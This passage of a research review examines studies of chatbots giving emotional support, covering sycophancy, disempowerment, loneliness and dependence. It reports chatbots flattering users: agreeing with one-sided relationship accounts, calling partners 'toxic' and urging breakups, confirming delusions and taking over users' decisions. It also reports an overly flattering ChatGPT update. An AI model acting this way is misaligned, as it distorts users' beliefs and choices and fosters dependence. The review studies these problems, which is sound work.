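With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.15 percent. An error of just a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate would change this estimate substantially. If the company assumed a rate of 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would get 0.04 percent, and if it assumed 0.9 percent, it would get 0.26 percent.

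OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote that compares its classifiers to tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish the classifiers' error rates with the estimates, so readers cannot correct for the errors. The consequences of an error also depend on what the company does after flagging a user. A reminder to take a break does little harm to someone wrongly flagged, but a message to a relative could do a lot.

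OpenAI also estimates that an update to ChatGPT cut replies that fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance by about 80 percent. This estimate measures only ChatGPT's replies, so users may remain as attached as before. Applying the standards also involves judgement. Clinicians who rated replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

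### Support and guidance from Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counts conversations rather than people. The company took about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and removed those in which Claude was mainly producing something, such as a story or a cover letter. It kept personal exchanges that people began for emotional or psychological reasons, including coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and relationship advice. These made up 2.9 percent of the total, with companionship and roleplay together accounting for less than 0.5 percent.

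These figures are compatible with the much higher ones from surveys. If all users had the same number of conversations, and a fifth of them used one in seven for such matters, about 2.9 percent of all conversations would fall into this category. Someone who uses a chatbot mostly for spreadsheets can still depend on a few conversations with it at night.

Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons such as a dangerous diet. Users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three, though the most common result was no change. Anthropic finds the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring, and it is evidence that these conversations don't typically make people sound worse. But people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in calmer language,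 so some improvement would appear even if the conversation did nothing for them.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6 percent of conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27 percent of these conversations, careers for 26 percent and relationships for 12 percent.

Another classifier looked for sycophancy by checking, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether it kept its position when challenged. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, as did the chatbot that told the husband he had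 given enough. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back, and users pushed back most often about relationships.

The spirituality figure is harder to interpret. A churchgoer who says that God forgives her may want help thinking within her faith, and a classifier that rewards disagreement could label a respectful reply as sycophantic. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It used the patterns it found to train Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in deliberately difficult tests on relationships. The company notes that other changes to the model may have contributed to the improvement.

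### Handing over judgement

The most direct evidence on deference comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A person is disempowered, in the paper's definition, to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could move someone in any of these directions.

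They prefer "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values. They compare the situation to seeing a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor could therefore mislead the patient, but most patients are better off for going.

The classifiers graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an online summary of the research, gives the severe rates as fractions:

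| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, across several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

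The last column covers moderate and severe cases, including users who acted on a false belief, or who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health, and fewer than 1 percent of those on software development. In one group of conversations about romance, Claude repeatedly labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The users generally asked for these verdicts and seldom objected to them, and some ended relationships based on them.

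The word "potential" matters here because a partner described as abusive may really be abusive, and then advice to leave could be sound. The classifier can't determine whether the description is true, because it reads the same one-sided account that Claude did. Its grades are also approximate. They came within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but a one-level difference is enough to turn a mild case into a moderate one and add it to the 8 percent. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

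Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of potential and across all subjects. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

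This finding gives limited reason to be wary of treating satisfaction as evidence of good advice. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The preference also didn't show up clearly in the model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. When the researchers used that model to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to get Claude to take over a decision, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

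Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise continued gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have had less reason to rate ordinary tasks as the models made fewer simple mistakes, which would have left personal conversations as a larger part of the sample.

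### Matching answers to logs on Character.AI

These studies all concern ChatGPT and Claude, which are general-purpose chatbots. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon studied a companion chatbot, Character.AI, using data from its users rather than from the company. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who use it, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories.

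When survey respondents had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8 percent chose companionship. But when they described in their own words their relationship with the chatbot they used most, 51.0 percent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Of the people who donated their conversations, 92.9 percent had at least one that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

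People who come for entertainment may gradually find company, or may be reluctant to name companionship as their main reason. The 12 percent figure therefore probably leaves out people for whom companionship matters but comes second. The 51 percent figure probably includes some people who are only role-playing, because Character.AI is also used for interactive fiction. Someone who writes "he's my boyfriend" may be describing a character's part in a story. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like exchanges can be part of a role-play rather than a continuing relationship.

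The two figures aren't interchangeable, but people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being whether the researchers judged companionship by the main reason, the description or the chat logs. As with the surveys of depression and AI use, the explanation may be that unhappy people are more likely to seek company from a chatbot. People with fewer close friends and relatives named companionship as their main reason more often. But the researchers found no sign that companionship use weakened the link between a small social circle and low well-being, which it might have done if chatbots made up for missing friends.

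### What the companies' records leave out

A company's records stop when the user closes the app. They can show that a chatbot advised a man to leave his wife, but not whether he left or whether he had described the marriage accurately. If a widow stops writing, she may have recovered, become worse or switched to another chatbot. Anthropic found that 22 percent of people who asked for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional. The other 78 percent may have had nobody else, or may have had no reason to mention anyone.

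Anthropic's studies also examine conversations one at a time, which makes them poorly suited to detecting dependence. Someone who writes to Claude every night for a year may have 365 unremarkable conversations, and a random sample will probably contain at most one of them. OpenAI followed individuals, but Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT doesn't collect much of the information they would have liked to account for, including users' gender and previous experience with AI.

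Outside researchers can't check most of this. Both companies have published many of the questions they gave their classifiers, so others can try them on different transcripts. But outside researchers can't draw their own sample of ChatGPT or Claude conversations, read the ones a classifier got wrong, or study users the company didn't choose. Even in the joint project with MIT, OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and analysed the ordinary conversations, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions.

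The companies have an interest in the results, but they have also published some that reflect badly on them, such as Claude's rate of sycophancy about spirituality. Privacy is a more lasting difficulty, because it limits outside access for good reasons. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking users to donate their chat histories, as with those from Character.AI or the Replika transcripts that other researchers have annotated, but these samples are smaller and less typical.

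Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. An interviewer could learn whether a husband who asked Claude for advice left his wife and how he feels about it now, but neither of them would know what he would have done if he had never asked.

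## Experiments on whether chatbots comfort people

Researchers can estimate what would have happened to a group of people without a chatbot by randomly assigning some people to talk to one and others to do something else. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

Many experiments on comfort measure whether a reply feels supportive to the reader, which is easier than measuring whether it relieves their distress. A widow could find a chatbot's message kinder than anything her family has said and still be unable to sleep that night.

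### Rating replies without knowing who wrote them

In a typical experiment, researchers collect short accounts of painful situations, have both people and language models answer them, and ask raters to score the answers without telling them who wrote which. The models' answers usually score higher. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Replies by freelance writers with a background in psychology received an average empathy score of 3.71, while replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the difference, since two of the three models wrote much shorter replies than the people did.

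*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* combines results from several such studies. All 19 of its comparisons favoured AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues give the average advantage as 0.54, while Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, give it as 0.55. The statistic, known as Cohen's d (0.54 is a close variant), measures the gap between two averages against the spread of the ratings:

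d = (average rating of AI replies − average rating of human replies) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a single rating tends to fall from the average. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's replies scored 0.47 points higher on average than the human writers' replies. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, about 1.2, gives a d of 0.39. If d is 0.55 and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply will outscore a randomly chosen human reply about 65 times in 100.

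The advantage also varies with the setting. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of studies of patient care, chatbots scored higher on empathy in 13 of 15 comparisons, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* estimates the advantage of messages written with AI over those from doctors alone at about one standard deviation. But that estimate comes from only four studies, whose results varied considerably, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.60 standard deviations.

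Gueorguieva and colleagues think that the models do well because they have learned a formula. A typical reply may open with "I'm so sorry", restate what the person wrote, reassure them that their feelings are normal, and then move to advice or information. The full template, which has more steps like these, fitted between 83 and 90 percent of the models' replies in the Reddit experiment and accounted for most of the text in those replies. Human replies varied more. In a second set of posts, 68 percent of the popular Reddit comments included something from the commenter's own life, which the models in the first experiment never did. Those models also rarely asked questions, so the reply that asked the widow how her husband took his tea would have been unusual.

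Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, makes a related argument in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. He compares the models' success to how the average of many guesses about an animal's weight can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. He explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that a model trained on the writing of countless people averages out any one person's clumsiness. If he is right, the high ratings need no special explanation. Ratings of single replies also can't show whether the formula loses its effect on someone who writes every night.

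### What happens when people know

Blind ratings don't show how people react when they know a reply comes from a machine, as nearly every real user does. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested whether this knowledge matters. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI wrote the reply and, separately, whether they labeled it as human or AI. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but the AI label made them feel less heard.

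The two effects can cancel out. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, note that when Yin's team labelled both kinds of reply correctly, people rated them about equally. In their own four experiments, however, 556 participants found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and AI kept its lead over human writers when participants knew the source. These participants were judging replies to someone else's troubles, and may be less consoled by AI replies to their own.

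Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments on whether people respond differently to the same words when they are labeled as human or AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* reports nine studies with 6,282 people in all. In one, described by Nautilus, about 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. Half expected a reply from ChatGPT and half from a person, but AI wrote every reply. Those who believed a person had written to them reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

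Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern with longer and shorter replies, different delays and different language models. Even people who thought they were hearing from a human gave lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as one would expect if consolation requires someone who cares. It should matter less for replies that only show an understanding of the problem.

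Blind comparisons therefore probably overstate how much comfort people get when they know they are talking to a chatbot. The label experiments are still consistent with chatbots comforting people, because the same reply can make people feel better when it comes from a chatbot and better still when it comes from a person.

### Letting people choose

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the source of the reply, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In the first three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in a series of situations and, for each one, picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI". The reply actually came from the source they picked. In the fourth study, people described six experiences of their own and chose a source for each, and the researchers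 then obtained replies to up to two of them.

| Participants | Situations | Authors of the human replies | Choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Imagined suffering | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 points |
| 196 students | Imagined suffering | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 points |
| 195 students | Imagined good and bad events | Crisis responders and other selected writers | 62.1% | 0.18 points |
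| 148 adults | Their own good and bad experiences | Members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 points |

The last column gives AI's lead for empathy on a seven-point scale, except in the first study, where it combines six ratings. Wenger and colleagues call the overall pattern a paradox because people preferred human empathy but rated AI's higher.

The preference for humans was mild. People choosing between two decks twenty times may well try both out of curiosity, and in the first study a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. AI's lead in the ratings was much smaller when skilled writers wrote the human replies, so some of its success in other studies reflects weaker human replies. The lead was also small when people wrote about their own lives. But both of those studies included happy events, for which comfort may matter less.

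The ratings are also limited because participants rated only replies from the source they had just picked, so AI's scores come from moments when people wanted to hear from AI. Shi and colleagues assigned partners at random after people had stated a preference, and found that only those who had preferred AI rated it above a human partner.

Wenger and colleagues also asked people how much effort had gone into each reply. They thought more had gone into the AI's replies, although AI can produce a reply in seconds. They may have judged effort by the text alone, or answered as if the AI were a person. The human in these experiments was always a stranger, whereas the widow could turn to her sister, who knew her husband and can come round the next day.

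### Loneliness after fifteen minutes, and after a week

To find out whether people are better off after talking to a chatbot, researchers need to measure how they feel before and after the conversation and compare them with people who did something else. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which reports several experiments with their own companion chatbot, Jessie.

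The first of these took place in April 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways, and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale:

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing she was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
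| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot Jessie helped about as much as another participant did, but that participant was a stranger doing a paid online task, with no particular reason to be good company. The comparison with doing nothing also overstates the chatbot's benefit, because people in that group had to sit without any device or company and became lonelier.

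Watching YouTube is a more realistic alternative for someone alone at night. De Freitas and colleagues report a statistically significant drop in loneliness after chatting but not after YouTube. This doesn't establish that the chatbot worked better, because the YouTube result narrowly missed statistical significance and the groups were small. That was partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results went in the same direction when they included those people.

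Participants who chatted with Jessie felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected to. People can be wrong about an experience they haven't had, which is a reason to be cautious about the surveys in which Americans predict that chatbots will hurt lonely people. But those surveys ask about long-term use, and this experiment lasted 15 minutes.

A year later the researchers ran a week-long version with a chatbot that used a newer model and stored what users had told it. One group chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only answered questions about their loneliness. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days of chatting, loneliness fell by about six points on average over a session. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six. One participant was pleased to have "someone (or something...I guess?) listen".

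Loneliness after each session was about five points lower than in the control group, but the gap did not grow over the week. Loneliness declined from day to day in both groups, and the researchers suggest that the daily questions may have seemed caring. The experiment is good evidence that people felt less lonely right after a chat, but it gives little sign that the relief built up. The control group had nothing pleasant to do for 15 minutes, so some of the gap may come from simply having a pleasant activity.

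De Freitas and colleagues dealt with that problem in another experiment by giving everyone a chatbot. They assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all built on the language model GPT-4 and differing mainly in their system prompts. They instructed the first, Jessie, to be caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant instructed to be formal and offer no emotional responses, and the third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

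Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and rose by half a point with the third chatbot. Jessie's warmer style probably caused much of the difference between Jessie and the assistant (d = 0.38), since everyone spent the same time typing to software. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant, and this feeling accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than their ratings of the chatbot's competence did. This finding relies on the same mediation analysis that Zheng and colleagues used for religious people, and it has the same weakness, because someone who feels less lonely for another reason may also give a higher rating for feeling heard.

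The assistant in this experiment was a poor stand-in for ChatGPT or Claude because the researchers had told it to be cold, whereas a general-purpose chatbot will usually respond warmly to someone who says she is lonely. The experiment shows that warmth matters, but not that companion chatbots comfort people four times as well as general-purpose ones.

Most participants weren't especially lonely either. Their average loneliness before a chat was about 36 out of 100. They also knew what the researchers were measuring, since they answered the same questions about loneliness before and after. To address this, the researchers ran another experiment, measuring loneliness only afterwards, and again found a benefit. A short chat with a warm chatbot seems to make people feel less lonely for a while.

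### The Therabot trial

Treating a mental illness is more ambitious than relieving a passing feeling. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College attempted it with Therabot, a therapy chatbot that runs on a language model, and reported the results in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025).

The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them for major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned people to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to use it every day for four weeks.

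Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51 percent on average among Therabot users with depression. Users also said they could trust and communicate with the chatbot about as well as with a mental health professional. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot users did better than people on the waiting list for all three conditions studied.

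The 51 percent figure includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. People tend to answer an advertisement for treatment when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. The waiting list measures that improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that depression scores fall from 20 to 10 with a chatbot and from 20 to 16 on a waiting list. The chatbot group has improved by 50 percent, but only six of those ten points came from being in that group.

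Even those six points wouldn't all be due to the conversations. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, while the others have a new app, a daily reminder and a reason to hope. To separate these influences, researchers need an active control, which gives the comparison group something equally engaging, such as a self-help course, a mood diary or a chatbot that makes small talk. This matters because even De Freitas and colleagues' formal assistant, which was told to show no emotion, reduced loneliness slightly. The Therabot trial is good evidence that offering people this program, with daily prompts, was better than making them wait, but it can't show how much of the benefit depended on what Therabot wrote.

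### Why the result doesn't carry over to ChatGPT

The trial tested a chatbot combined with human supervision. Heinz and colleagues designed Therabot to use evidence-based techniques, and staff monitored its conversations during the trial so that they could contact a participant if, for example, he wrote that he wanted to die or Therabot gave him bad advice. People who turn to a general-purpose chatbot for comfort have no clinician monitoring their conversations.

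She also decides how to use the chatbot. Nobody has checked what is troubling her or whether a chatbot is suitable for it. She can talk until dawn, ask it to stop suggesting that she ring her sister, or turn from her grief to a question about her medication. A therapy chatbot may have been built to bring her back to an exercise, but a general-purpose one will usually let her direct the conversation, and its training may have rewarded it for agreeing with her.

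Heinz and colleagues similarly distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which can be highly engaging but, they write, "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". A company can also change a general-purpose chatbot at any time, as OpenAI did with the flattering update of April 2025, so a trial's results may not apply to later versions.

A general-purpose chatbot wouldn't necessarily do worse in a similar trial, and it might do better, since current models are far more capable than those available when the Dartmouth team ran its study. But the Therabot result can't settle the question either way, and a company that cites it to support a different chatbot is relying on a test of someone else's product.

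### Grief, fear of death and spiritual distress

Wenger and colleagues came closest to studying grief in one of their imagined situations. Participants read that they were on their way to tell their father how much they cared about him and found an ambulance outside the house. He had died in his sleep. Participants then wrote three words for how they felt, picked a deck and rated the reply.

A person can do that in a couple of minutes and then move on to the next situation. It is a reasonable way to compare two condolence messages, but a poor guide to what helps someone whose father has died, particularly months later, when the messages have stopped. Neither Wenger and colleagues nor De Freitas and colleagues recruited people because they were bereaved. The Therabot team selected participants for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Some of them may have been grieving, but the trial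 wasn't designed to test whether the chatbot helped with grief.

The loneliness results may not extend to grief. A lonely person may feel better with almost any attentive company, and a chatbot can supply a version of it. But a widow misses her husband in particular, and talking to a chatbot about him might comfort her that night but might also leave her missing him more. A useful experiment would randomly offer bereaved people a chatbot, regular calls from a trained volunteer, or neither, and follow their grief, sleep and contact with friends for at least several months.

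Fear of death and religious guilt would be harder to study because people want more than to feel better. The churchgoer who stayed away while her father was dying could have a much lower distress score after an experiment and still not believe she is forgiven.

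## Experiments on dependence and on whom people turn to next

When a chatbot comforts people, they have a reason to go back to it, but most experiments on comfort end before they can. Several research teams have run trials of two to four weeks, long enough to look for early signs of emotional overreliance and for changes in whom people would turn to next.

### The 28-day trial of ChatGPT

The best-known of these experiments is the trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran alongside their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

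The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes of use with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an expressive one. One third received daily prompts about personal matters, another third received daily prompts about non-personal matters, and the rest could talk about anything.

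Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between groups. This finding replaces an earlier MIT Media Lab summary of the trial, which reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users.

"No significant effect" leaves room for small ones. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

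people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²,

where d is the true difference in standard deviations and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With about 327 people per topic, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.1.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

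The trial also lost most of the people who signed up. Shi and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, report that 2,539 people enrolled, 1,911 completed the first survey and 1,394 completed the four weeks. After exclusions, 981 remained, or 39 percent. The researchers removed 644 people for missing too many daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. Some of them may have found the chatbot dull or upsetting, so the results describe people willing to talk to ChatGPT nearly every day for a month. Losses this large can also make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable if different kinds of people leave each group.

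### People who chatted for longer

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is the trial's most alarming result, but it is only correlational, because the researchers set a five-minute minimum and let participants decide how much longer to chat. As with the surveys of distress, people may have chatted for longer because they already felt worse.

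People who trusted ChatGPT more and found it more socially attractive also scored higher on dependence and problematic use. So did people with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships, according to the MIT Media Lab's summary. The study's design can't establish that any of these links is causal, according to the same summary. To test whether long sessions do harm, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to limited time with the chatbot.

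Repeated surveys can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. 404 Media describes a study that questioned more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that the two were linked in both directions. Lonely people may use chatbots more and become lonelier as a result, but another event, such as a divorce during that year, could produce the same pattern.

### Comparisons with word games, journals and other people

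Unlike the ChatGPT trial, two smaller trials compared people who used a chatbot with people who did not. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days with either Replika or word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. But by the same rule of thumb, groups of fewer than 80 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

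The Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. They were asked whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A high score might mean that Replika had made them keener on company, or that it hadn't given them as much as they wanted. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their answers to a separate questionnaire about their social lives didn't reflect this.

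UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the University of British Columbia in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a chatbot or keeping a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. The result fits the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people felt less lonely after each chat but the relief did not build up. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, notes that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a chatbot might help isolated elderly adults more.

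### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Loneliness and dependence scales may be slow to show a change in someone's habits, so Shi and colleagues asked people more directly whom they would choose to confide in. They ran a survey and two experiments, then analysed answers to a similar question from the 28-day trial.

In the survey and at the start of both experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience, happy or painful, and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. Between 63 and 76 percent chose the AI. Wenger and colleagues' participants had tended to prefer a person, perhaps because they expected a single written reply, which carries less risk of being judged than a live conversation with a stranger.

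People's expectations support that explanation. On seven-point scales, they expected a human to be 0.79 points more supportive than an AI, but also 1.32 points more judgemental. These two beliefs predicted their choices better than their views on confidentiality or the quality of advice did. People who chose the AI expected nearly as much support from it as from a person and far less judgement, while those who chose the human expected much more support from a person and no difference in judgement.

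The experiments then randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes with either an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had asked for, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

The AI had a clear lead only among people who had asked for it, who were more satisfied with the AI than with a person by 1.22 points out of seven. People who had asked for a human but got the AI were also somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a person, but they did not find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable. A language model that graded the conversations rated the AI equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted it, so the difference seems to come from how people received its replies. The human listeners were a weak comparison,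 because they were untrained participants who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whom people would prefer to talk to about their next significant emotional experience, an AI companion or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 percent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. Counting how many people in each group had asked for the AI at the start gives a fuller picture:

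| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap between the groups arose because five minutes with a stranger made many people more willing to confide in strangers. Shi and colleagues emphasise that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose it again. That is true in comparison with talking to a stranger, but the AI group's preferences hardly changed overall.

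The most likely reason is that, after talking to a stranger, people rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, though no more supportive. After talking to the AI, they rated it 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgemental than expected. If people turn to chatbots because they fear judgement, some of that fear appears to be mistaken and fairly easy to correct.

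The changes in the table are less certain than the gap between the two groups, because the questions were worded slightly differently before and after the conversation and no comparison group went without one. The gap is also uncertain, because the software moved people to the AI group if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes, and the human group lost more people to technical problems and short conversations. People also answered right after the conversation, while it was fresh in their minds.

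### Preferences after a month

The 28-day trial addresses that last weakness. Before and after the trial, participants chose whom they would prefer for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference. The share who picked a chatbot rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who picked a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

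The shift was concentrated in two of the three topic groups:

| Assigned topic | Included a chatbot, before and after | Included a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group serves as a control. Its members had the same daily task but their preferences barely changed, so familiarity with the software doesn't explain the shift. After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of including a chatbot were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open group. Preference for humans fell significantly more than in the non-personal group only among people who had personal conversations.

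Before the trial began, 31.6 percent of the personal group included a chatbot, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference. One possible cause is that people uneasy about confiding in software dropped out of the personal group, leaving those most open to persuasion. Statistical adjustment reduces this problem but may not remove it.

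Shi and colleagues also looked at people's conversations with ChatGPT. The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings or expressed empathy or affection, the more likely that person was to choose a chatbot at the end and the less likely to choose a human. People who shared more problems showed the same pattern. These correlations are hard to separate, because a person who shares more problems gives ChatGPT more feelings to validate.

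### Path dependence, and stumbling into emotional use

Shi and colleagues call their results evidence of path dependence, meaning that getting support from one source makes a person more likely to choose it again. A simple model is a bag holding one ball for the chatbot and one for a widow's sister. Each night the widow draws a ball, talks to whichever it stands for, and puts it back with another of the same kind. The odds are even on the first night. If she draws the chatbot, they are two to one in its favour the next night, and if she draws it on each of the first three nights, they rise to four to one. Two widows who start with identical bags can end up with very different habits because of chance differences in the first week, such as whether the sister was awake.

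The five-minute experiments tested only people's first choice of whom to turn to next. They found a pull towards both chatbots and people, and the pull towards people was stronger. In real life, a widow's choice may also change because she gets bored with the chatbot or because her sister rings.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that the pull is nevertheless stronger with AI than with people. A friend may be asleep, distracted or tired of the subject, while a chatbot answers warmly at any hour. Each good experience with a chatbot makes calling someone seem harder and more uncertain by comparison. Companies that profit from return visits have little reason to weaken this effect.

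The essay also claims that most people don't set out to get emotional support from AI. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague it is for. The chatbot sympathises, and the worker is quicker to complain the next time. Friendships at work often begin the same way. If emotional use usually starts like this, laws that cover only companion apps will miss most of it. The essay proposes that general-purpose chatbots should tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support.

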